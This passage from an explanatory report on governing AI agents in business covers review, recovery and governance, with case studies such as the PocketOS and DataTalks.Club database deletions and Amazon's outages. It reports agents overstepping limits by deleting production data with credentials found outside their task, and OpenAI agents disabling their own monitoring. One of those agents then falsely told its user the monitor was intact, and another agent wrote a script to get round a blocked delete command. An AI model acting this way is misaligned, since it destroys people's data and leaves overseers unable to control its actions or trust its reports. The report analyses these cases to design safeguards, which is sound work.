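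Some customers combine human approval with the classifier. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who lets agents run experiments overnight in auto mode. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back to manual approval and reads each comment before it goes out. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands, so neither the classifier nor a tired person has to decide on them.

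The time review takes is another reason to be selective. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 refunds would take 333 hours. Checking only the largest 3% would take 10 hours, leaving reviewers time to open each order and read the customer's message. The $86 refund would probably not be among them, so the shop would have to accept that loss or find it afterwards.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers have the expertise to judge the work, rotate between tasks to limit fatigue, and not benefit personally from approving the work. A support manager whose bonus depends on closing cases quickly would be a poor choice to approve refunds.

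A company can also test its reviewers, as it tests its automated checks, by occasionally placing a realistic mistake in the queue, such as a refund of the wrong order. The planted mistake should have no effect even if a reviewer approves it. The queue also needs correct refunds, to reveal reviewers who catch every planted mistake only because they reject everything.

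## Recovering from a wrong action: the PocketOS database deletion

When a wrong action gets past every guardrail and reviewer, the company's chances of repairing the damage depend largely on earlier decisions, such as where it keeps its backups and how much access each password gives. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. PocketOS got the data back about two days later, from a copy that only its cloud provider could reach.

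### One request, nine seconds

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at the cloud provider Railway.

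It needed an API token, in effect a password, to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. The volume held the live production database, and the deletion also removed its backups. The newest backup PocketOS could still find was three months old.

The request to delete the volume was well formed, and the token permitted it. The request identified the volume by an ID starting with 3d2c42fb, which doesn't indicate what it refers to. If the volume had held only test data, deleting it might have been a clumsy but harmless repair.

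Published accounts disagree about the dates, but most of the differences can be reconciled.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the volume, and Crane alerts Railway within ten minutes |
| Saturday 25 April | Rental customers arrive for bookings that are missing from the database; PocketOS falls back on the three-month-old backup |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data |
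| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its own account |

The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April, which fits Crane's references to a Friday afternoon and to a Railway announcement the day before. Leib (2026), in ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, dates it a day too late. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's announcement of the recovery dated 27 April, probably because of a time difference.

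OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions a 30-hour outage. Crane had been waiting roughly that long when he published his account. By then, PocketOS's customers were working again with old data, but the missing data had not been recovered.

Leib reports that Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, both say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. But Crane had written that he alerted Cooper publicly on Friday and got a reply. Thirty minutes was therefore the time the repair took once the right person was working on it, and most of the two days was spent waiting for that to happen.

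Railway says PocketOS has all its data back. Even a complete copy of Friday's database would lack the bookings that rental companies entered over the weekend, so someone would still have had to merge those bookings into it.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane called this a written confession, and many news reports repeated it.

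The reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The model generated it from its context, which now included a question asking for an explanation, and presumably also the deletion command and the project's rules. Given that context, the model was likely to write an answer that goes through the rules and admits to breaking them, whether or not that answer describes the process that produced the command. The Verge's note on the incident, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, similarly advises readers to take details reported by the chatbot with a grain of salt.

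The rule that the reply quotes in full doesn't quite fit the deletion. It forbids destructive git commands, such as a force-push, unless the user asks for them, but git manages versions of code and has nothing to do with Railway's volumes. The model applied the rule to the deletion afterwards. That is a reasonable reading, but we can't infer from it whether the rule influenced the model beforehand.

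The trace from before the deletion would be better evidence than the agent's confession. It would show which files the agent opened and whether any tool result had linked that volume ID to staging. If one had, the fault may lie in the tool or the configuration. Otherwise, the agent made up the connection. The two faults need different repairs, and a company can't determine from the confession which repair it needs.

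### Five controls and what happened to each

| Control | What it compares | On 24 April | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model's plan with rules in its own input | Present, but did not prevent the deletion | Crane asked for enforcement outside the model |
| Token scope | The request with the token's permissions | The token allowed everything | Railway said it would make the choice of scope clearer |
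| Confirmation | The target with what a person means to delete | Absent from the API | Railway added a delay instead |
| Separate backups | Nothing | Railway had a copy elsewhere, but PocketOS could not see it | Railway delayed the deletion of backups too |
| Delayed deletion | Nothing | Worked only in the dashboard | Railway extended it to the API |

The instructions came from Cursor's built-in prompt and PocketOS's project rules, and no separate program checked the request against them. Crane also points out that Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy a production environment. To stop this command, a guardrail would have had to detect the word `volumeDelete` inside an otherwise ordinary web request.

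Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, but Abdelwahab, in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower ones, including tokens for a single project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

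A token that worked in fewer places might not have prevented the deletion. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token to manage them would have needed access to production, so it could also have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token limited to one kind of operation. Abdelwahab's three types of token differ only in where they work. The fourth method he lists, in which a user grants an outside app specific permissions, comes closer to what PocketOS needed.

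The API required no confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts rely on this, because they send a request and expect it to run. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as approval by text message or email. Requiring the volume's name would be weaker, since an agent can type it. A message to a person might have prevented this deletion if it had identified the volume as a production volume, which was not clear from the ID. A provider would have to reserve such messages for the few operations that destroy data to avoid approval fatigue.

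The volume's backups would have helped if the database had become corrupted, but a request to delete the volume removed the backups too. Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every customer's data in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but he does not specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway says it is also separating backups from volumes.

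Other Railway customers could not count on the same recovery. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API request. A Railway employee replied before the PocketOS incident that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

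Since the incident, a volume deleted through the API also stays recoverable for 48 hours. This would have let PocketOS recover its data, but it protects only against deleting a volume. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a business lost its bookings and financial records to a command inside the database itself. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help, but was told that Railway could not undo the command because the volume was intact and the command counted as a valid action by the user. The same would apply if an agent deleted the wrong rows.

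### DataTalks.Club: another copy that only the provider could see

Two months earlier, DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, had a similar accident. The deletion took place on 26 February, according to founder Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), although the press covered it in March. The lost database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores.

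Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. His was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no existing infrastructure when he ran it on his new computer and began to build a second set. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer, and the agent unpacked it and overwrote the new state file without his noticing.

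The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This made sense to Grigorev, and he let the agent run the command. But the state file now listed the production system, so Terraform deleted that system and the database's snapshots.

The command was correct for the state file that Grigorev and the agent had in mind a few minutes earlier. A reviewer who checked only the command would have found little wrong with it, and Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, didn't notice a problem. Comparing the list of resources Terraform was about to delete with the list of duplicates would have exposed the mistake. In an interview with the incident-management company Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he had asked to see such a list before the earlier deletions.

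Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, had a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's account. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS restored the snapshot 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. As with PocketOS, the customer's own backups were deleted along with the database, and the data was recovered from a copy he did not control.

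A nightly snapshot also misses any changes made after it runs. Grigorev's ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at about 11 p.m., so restoring that snapshot would lose anything students submitted in the 21 hours between. He doesn't report any such loss. Companies can lose less data with point-in-time recovery, which stores a continuous log of changes as well as snapshots and replays the log up to a chosen moment. Railway offers this for its databases.

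Afterwards, Grigorev switched on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform's control. Every night a program now restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that the backup is usable, which a list of successful backups doesn't show. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Fortune (2026) quotes him admitting that he had "over-relied on the AI agent", though he doesn't blame the model for running a command he had seen and allowed.

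He argues in the Rootly interview that limiting access works better than blocking commands. He mentions a post about a coding agent that could not run a delete command, so it wrote a Python script that did the same thing. If a company blocks one way of reaching the production database, an agent with the right credentials may find another.

Such accidents have continued with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

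### Rollback, compensation and confinement

Both companies recovered by rollback, which restores an earlier stored state. Two other ways to handle wrong actions are compensation, which offsets an earlier action with a new one, and confinement, which limits in advance how much damage an action can do. Computer scientists developed rollback and compensation long before language models, but agents gave companies a new reason to combine them with confinement. If a company can reverse or limit the damage, it can let an agent act first and check the result later.

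Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for language-model agents in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than the code or command that will produce it. Their software, also called GoEX, therefore runs the action, shows the user the outcome, and offers to undo it. For actions that can't be undone, it restricts which services the agent can reach.

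GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. It can hold the change in an open transaction and make it permanent only if the user approves. The database guarantees that a cancelled change leaves the data unchanged, but other users may have to wait for the decision. GoEX can also apply the change immediately and have the language model write a second command that reverses it. This keeps the database available, but the model may write the wrong command.

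Suppose the shop has 50 kettles in stock and its agent writes off 10 of them by mistake, leaving 40 in the records. The shop then sells 3 before anyone notices, so the records show 37.

| Repair | Resulting stock | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier database | 50 | No, the 3 sales have disappeared |
| Run the command "set stock to 50" | 50 | No, the count ignores the 3 sales |
| Run the command "add 10 to stock" | 47 | Yes |

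GoEX tests a generated undo command in a small artificial database by running the action, then the undo, and comparing the result with the starting state. Both commands in the table would pass, because nobody buys a kettle between the action and the undo. Their results differ only when someone else has changed the same record during that time.

Patil and colleagues also let developers supply a list of undo actions they have checked themselves, and then restrict the agent to that list. This is safer for a company whose agents do a limited set of jobs. The shop could write the reverse of a stock correction once, as an addition or subtraction, so the model would never have to generate it.

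For confinement, GoEX keeps passwords and tokens in a local vault and releases only those the task needs. In the simplest version, it looks for the name of a service in the user's request, so a request to send a Slack message releases the user's Slack credentials but not their bank credentials. The PocketOS agent's task was in staging, so a rule like this might have kept the Railway token from it if the token had been in the vault, but it was in a file the agent could read.

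Patil and colleagues describe a design but do not measure how often its generated undo commands work. They also acknowledge that checking the result is not always best. For example, an auditor's report may look fine even though the auditor skipped half the work.

### What researchers have built since

Several newer systems deal with actions that reach external services. In their study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues describe three main types.

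| Type | What the system keeps | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and restore, as in AgentRewind | A copy of the agent's context and of the environment it controls | Effects on outside services, or on anyone who has already read the data |
| Staging, as in Cordon | Outgoing actions, held back until a check has approved them all | Actions already released, and errors that the check does not cover |
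| Effect log | A record of each irreversible action and its result | Actions missing from the log |

Staging holds an agent's actions before they take effect, so a company can cancel a wrong email before it goes out, which is much easier than undoing it afterward. The delay is acceptable for some tasks but not others. A shop can easily hold refunds until the evening and cancel the wrong ones, but an agent that answers customers in a live chat can't hold back its replies.

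These systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any way to roll back. Agents also have trouble recognising when they need to recover. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark that put agents into 2,250 desktop situations in which something had already gone wrong. The best result for noticing the error was 44%.

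### A restored agent that pays twice

A restore can cause a new error. Suppose the shop's agent correctly refunds $64 for the kettle, but the connection fails before the payment system's confirmation arrives. The harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from just before the refund. The money has left the shop's account, but the restored context has no record of the refund, so the agent issues it again.

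A standard protection against repeated payment requests is the idempotency key, a label the sender attaches to identify the payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment system returns the first result and sends no more money. This works well when ordinary software resends a stored request word for word, but an agent writes the request again and may change the wording.

| | Before the restore | After the restore |
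|---|---|---|
| Order and amount | 1179, $64 | 1179, $64 |
| Note | "Kettle arrived cracked" | "Refund for cracked kettle" |
| Key calculated from the whole request | 7f3a | c21e |
| Payment system's response | Pays $64 | Pays another $64 |

The customer now has $128. Each request looks correct, and the duplicate check worked as designed, because the two keys it compared were different. Wang and colleagues report that in recovery benchmarks, half or more of the simplest retries produced duplicate effects. One of those benchmarks, *UndoBench* (2026), measures recovery separately from skill at the task and also reports severe duplication when confirmations went missing. It is a small test, with 12 groups of tasks and one fault per run.

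The shop can avoid this by calculating the key from what the payment is for, as the system described in *Mnemosyne* (2026) does. In the paper's example, an agent tries to charge a $250 hotel deposit a second time under a new key. The system finds that the charge is for a deposit already paid or pending, and either rejects the request or passes it on for investigation.

Someone has to define what counts as the same payment. If the shop's key contains only the order number and the word "damage", it will block a legitimate second refund when a customer orders two kettles and both arrive cracked. If the key contains the agent's free-text note, it will let duplicates through. No key would stop the grinder refund, because it was the first refund on order 1182.

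Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) explains that payment services keep them for a limited time, so a company has to make sure that

longest possible delay between two attempts < lifetime of the key

If a service kept its keys for 24 hours and a company took two days to restore its systems, as PocketOS did, the service would treat even an identical request as new.

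An effect log deals with both problems if it is stored outside the checkpoint. When the restored agent requests the refund again, the harness finds the earlier payment in the log and returns the stored confirmation. If the log shows that the agent sent a request but never received a response, the harness has to check with the payment system whether the refund went through before trying again. *Always-On Agents* recommends such a record for permissions too, because a restore can otherwise bring back access that was revoked after the checkpoint.

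### Effects that nobody can take back

Sending an email creates a copy that the sender doesn't control. Patil and colleagues point out that GoEX could undo the deletion of an email by saving a copy first, but couldn't undo sending one to the wrong person. Some mail services delay sending a message for a short time so that users can recall it. After that, the sender can only send an apology or a correction.

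Disclosed data is worse, because the company can't make the recipient forget it. The company can change a password that an agent reveals, but not a customer's medical history or home address. It can ask the recipient to delete the information, but it usually can't check that they did.

Restoring a database also doesn't undo the decisions people made while the data was missing. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, customers stood at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings. The rental companies spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, with Crane's help. The database was back on Sunday, too late to spare the companies that work or change what any customer had decided to do in the meantime.

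Some newer customers were missing from the old backup, but the payment service Stripe, which keeps its own records, went on charging them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks, but that estimate came before Railway recovered the data, so the actual work may have been much less. The example shows that rolling back one system can create new errors, because outside systems that exchanged records with it keep their later versions, which no longer match.

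### When nobody notices in time

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club had the advantage that a missing database stops the service. Crane could therefore alert Railway within ten minutes, and Grigorev found out when his website failed to load. The 48-hour window, the provider's hidden copies and the offer of an undo button all depend on somebody noticing quickly, because none of them includes a comparison that could detect an error and alert someone.

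A plausible mistake doesn't interrupt operations, so it can go unnoticed. Failures in Wu's personal assistant stayed silent for up to 60 days, long after a two-day recovery window would have closed. Older backups may still exist, but they become less useful every day. If the shop handles 300 orders a day and discovers the grinder refund after three weeks, restoring the database to the minute before the refund would remove about 6,300 later orders to correct one.

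Point-in-time recovery can help if it doesn't overwrite the current database. Railway restores the earlier version as a new service beside the existing one, so staff can compare the two and replace only the records that are wrong. This is practical when they know which records to check. If an agent has been misreading one clause of the returns policy for three weeks, the earlier database doesn't show which refunds the agent got wrong, and someone has to review the cases.

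Patil and colleagues warned that when feedback comes late, other parts of a system may already have acted on the error. An employee may have turned down a warranty claim on the grinder because the records show it as refunded. The accountant may have closed the month with the wrong figure, and the warehouse may still be waiting for a grinder that the customer was never going to send back. Correcting order 1182 doesn't undo any of this. The shop has to find each decision that relied on the wrong record and ask the person who made it to reconsider.

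## Company governance: Amazon's outages and the sign-off rule

Someone at the shop has to trace the decisions that relied on the wrong refund, and someone has to decide whether the agent may keep issuing refunds in the meantime. Governance means deciding in advance who these people are and what they may do.

| Arrangement | In the shop | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | An entry lists the refund agent's tools, data and permissions | Later actions |
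| Named owner | The head of customer support answers for the agent and can change its instructions | Later actions |
| Risk tier | Refunds above $200 count as high risk and need a person's approval | Later actions, through the checks it assigns |
| Change approval | A second engineer must approve new refund software before it goes live | The change under review |
| Incident review | Staff trace the grinder refund to its cause and repair it | Later actions |
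| Authority to shut down | The shift supervisor can revoke the agent's access to payments | Actions the agent has not yet carried out |

Only change approval and a shutdown can stop a particular action. A shutdown would have come too late for the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, but it can prevent further actions by the agent. The other arrangements work more slowly, but a shutdown may depend on them. For example, if the register is out of date, the supervisor may not know which credentials to revoke.

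### Amazon's outages and the two accounts of them

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in mainland China to Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

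Amazon's shopping site then had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. During one, customers could not check out or see prices for nearly six hours. Amazon held a meeting about the outages on 10 March. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics.

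Amazon disputes much of this reporting.

| Point in dispute | Press reports | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the December interruption | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | Somebody had misconfigured a role, which is a user error |
| A second AI-related event | It also affected AWS | It happened in another part of Amazon |
| AI's part in the March outages | AI-assisted changes contributed to a pattern of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
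| The sign-off rule | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |

The two accounts of the December interruption are compatible. Amazon says in its February reply that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. Any tool or person using the role would have had the same excessive access, but that access only made the deletion possible. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Kiro made a bad choice and the role's permissions allowed it, so a better agent or a narrower role might have prevented the interruption.

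In March, Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that the cause was unrelated to AI. That claim is hard to accept without qualification, although the wiki could have misled a person reading it directly. Amazon's denial that AI wrote any of the code does not rule out AI assistance, because a person can type a change that AI helped with.

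It is unclear how many incidents involved AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and that the later one omitted the reference to AI-assisted changes. Amazon may have removed the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Some engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, a claim Amazon also disputes. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 does not belong in the count because Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

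The dispute over the sign-off rule may be partly about wording. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change and had to use a documentation and approval tool. If the rule applied to everyone who changed these systems, Amazon could have tightened review without a requirement specific to AI users. But that would not explain the briefing note's sentence about junior and mid-level engineers, so whether there was a separate rule for AI-assisted changes is still in dispute. Amazon does confirm one new requirement, mandatory peer review for production access at AWS, which it introduced after the December interruption.

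### What a second engineer could have caught

In a sign-off, a reviewer checks a proposed change against what they know about the system. A reviewer who saw that Kiro was about to delete a live environment would probably have stopped it. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a digest of press reports, Kiro normally needed approval from two people but was running with its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. If so, the sign-off rule already existed, and the agent's permissions let it act without approval.

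The incident with the outdated wiki would have been harder to catch. It was probably the one on 2 March, which NDTV says Amazon's AI assistant Q had helped to trigger. Customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. A senior engineer might have rejected the change if they knew the wiki was out of date, but checking the change against the wiki would not have revealed the error.

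A rule for AI-assisted changes also requires a way to recognise them. In this incident, a person acted on a tool's advice, and the resulting change may have looked like any other. A rule that covers every change to a Tier-1 system avoids this problem, but people then have to review many changes made without AI.

The outage on 5 March was much larger, with 6.3 million lost orders according to NDTV. Someone had deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Another approval rule would not prevent this unless the deployment software blocks unapproved changes.

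Amazon has a long-standing incident review process, called Correction of Error, which it says it applies even when customers notice nothing. The December review led to new safeguards at AWS. Three months later, a change reached production without approval in the retail business, where those safeguards may never have applied. A company-wide register could help reviewers of one incident find the other teams whose tools have the same kind of access.

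### Review capacity when output doubles

Sign-off takes time from the engineers who know the systems best. Suppose two senior engineers approve the work of eight junior ones, each of whom submits 21 changes a month. Each senior engineer reviews about four changes per working day, which takes 1.3 hours at 20 minutes per change. If AI tools raise each junior engineer's output to 44 changes a month, each senior engineer spends 2.8 hours a day on reviews.

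Those rates of output come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at an unnamed software firm. The firm's chief technology officer had called for merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer to double. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The firm's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

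The number of pull requests grew, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

| | For every 100 pull requests before | In April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

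People therefore wrote comments on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many went through without any human review. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading or none, and it's impossible to tell which from the data. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. Their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%, though coverage is a poor measure of how many errors they find.

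Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the calculation was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For one group, which the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before agents arrived.

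Review is rarer in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person with AI had no outside review or comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that agents did much of the reviewing that took place. These figures are a poor guide to companies, since many open-source projects have nobody available to review, but they show that a "reviewed" label may not mean that a person examined the code.

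He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Amazon's leadership had set a goal that 80% of its engineers use Kiro weekly, according to Engadget. A goal like that gives reviewers more work, so the company should estimate beforehand how many hours of review it will need.

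### What a revert rate misses

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly at the firm He and colleagues studied. If weaker review had let through a lot more broken code, engineers should have had to undo more of it. He and colleagues reasonably take the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up.

Engineers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change, and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Often they write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at this firm, faster than pull requests overall, but the data do not show whether they repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, although He and colleagues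 could not check whether the fixes touched the same files.

Growth can also lower the rate by itself. If engineers revert 2% of changes a month after merging them, and the number of changes grows from 1,000 to 1,100 over that month, the revert rate is

20 / 1,100 ≈ 1.8%

even though the code is no better. And the rate counts changes, not harm. The error behind Amazon's 120,000 lost orders would count as one revert at most, the same as undoing a misspelt button label. The December deletion might not count at all, because an agent can delete an environment without submitting a pull request.

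The shop would have the same problem if it judged its agent by the share of refunds that staff later reverse, because staff would reverse the grinder refund only if someone found it.

### Governing credentials, logs or the agent's reasoning

Change approval, access limits and logs all work from outside the agent. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, by the research firm Forrester, argues that these controls are not enough because they were designed for software that follows instructions. An agent works out its steps as it goes, and a series of permitted steps can produce a forbidden result. Forrester proposes five tests of whether a company would notice such a result, most of which can be turned into checks on results.

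| Forrester's test | What a company could check without reading the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|
| The limit is $1,000 per payment, so an agent pays $5,000 in five parts | The total paid against each invoice |
| An agent opens 200 customer records one at a time and compiles them into a database | The number of records opened for one task |
| Five agents each message the same customer on the same day | Messages per customer, counted across all agents |
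| An agent asks a manager to approve a supplier but omits a lawsuit and a failed audit | The supplier's file, which separate software fetches for the manager |
| Asked for the cheapest suitable cloud provider, an agent recommends one that costs 40% more | The recommendation against the original request |

The check in the first row comes from Forrester's own survey of products. One type of product ties each payment to an invoice and allows only one payment per invoice, which Forrester notes "does not require understanding the agent's plan at all". This supports the main reply to Forrester's argument, which is that a company can govern what an agent is authorized to do and what results it produces, but not how it thinks. A company that rents an agent from a vendor may never see the agent's plans. Even visible reasoning may not describe what caused the action, as with the PocketOS agent's "confession".

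A weakness of the reply is that somebody has to think of each forbidden result beforehand. Access to the agent's plan can also help with plausible mistakes, but only if the plan names the product. A company that can see its agent's plans should therefore include them in its comparisons, and still check the payment.

### CAGE-1, a framework without a test

Some frameworks are designed to combine all these arrangements in one procedure. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes scoring an agent on 12 dimensions, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour when something fails. Each score runs from 0, for behaviour nobody controls, to 4, for behaviour that software enforces, monitors and records well enough to replay. A card for each agent lists its business owner, tools, limits and risk level. An agent should score at least 3, which means enforcement by software, on the high-risk dimensions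 before it goes into production.

In the main example, a finance agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000. The requester may create payments but may not approve any above $50,000. The agent can prepare the payment, but the software holds it until an approver signs, and stores a receipt showing which condition was unmet. The check therefore acts on a single payment, while the scoring affects only whether and how the company deploys the agent.

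Nobody has yet shown that the *CAGE-1* framework works better than what companies already do. The paper has a table in which the controls raise the finance agent's scores and a column is headed "observed difference", but Sure describes the cases as illustrative scenarios. The evaluation section explains how a company could try the framework on three to five agents but reports no such trial. A real test would involve planting errors in the work of agents with and without the controls, then measuring how many took effect and how much correct work the controls delayed.

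Sure acknowledges that the framework cannot correct ambiguous policies or wrong identity data. The framework would also have difficulty with the grinder refund, which was authorised and within policy. To catch this error, the evaluators would have to include a scenario in which a customer has two orders and the agent picks the wrong one. The framework's method allows for such a scenario but includes no instruction to consider it.

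### Monitoring that an agent can switch off

All of this depends on records and alerts that keep working while the agent is running. In a report updated on 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the report's account of both incidents.

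On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the history of Slack, the workplace chat service, and treated that instruction as a reason to disable the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed the program's connection to the monitor so that the code would match a reference version. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and read a routine instruction as permission to weaken them.

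These may have been honest errors of interpretation, like that of the agent that took "cancel my job" as permission to delete whichever job it guessed was meant. OpenAI suggests that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. According to the Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI has also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

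The remedy is largely the same whether the cause was a misunderstanding or evasion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that neither run stopped automatically and quotes a cybersecurity researcher's warning that monitoring is unreliable if the monitored agent can disable it. OpenAI has since revised one of its review checks. A company can go further by running the monitor under an account the agent cannot use and keeping the monitor's settings out of any code the agent may edit. The payment system, for instance, can send its own record of each refund to the monitor, so the agent has no part in reporting it.

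The company also has to notice when monitoring stops, because a disabled alert and a day without errors both produce no warnings. The software that starts the agents can count the runs, and a separate program can compare that count with the number of runs the monitor received. If 400 runs started and the monitor received 399, somebody should look for the missing one. The monitor may also detect problems but fail to deliver its warnings, which a harmless test alert every hour would expose.

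## Legal and supervisory duties: logs, human oversight and liability

A company can change or ignore its own rules for agents, and as of December 2026 laws and supervisors limit that freedom only loosely. The EU has a binding law, but its duties on logging and human oversight do not apply yet. US bank supervisors' guidance on checking models excludes agents, and their newer guide for examiners sets no requirements. Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary. Liability, by contrast, makes a company pay after its agent has harmed someone.

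### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging and human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent's classification depends mainly on its use. One that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but agents that issue refunds, enter invoices or write code usually would not. If the shop also let its agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, that part of its work might count as credit assessment.

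The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its business. The deployer's duties below come from *Article 26*, an official summary by the European Commission.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events, in enough detail to trace how it worked |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
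| 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents |

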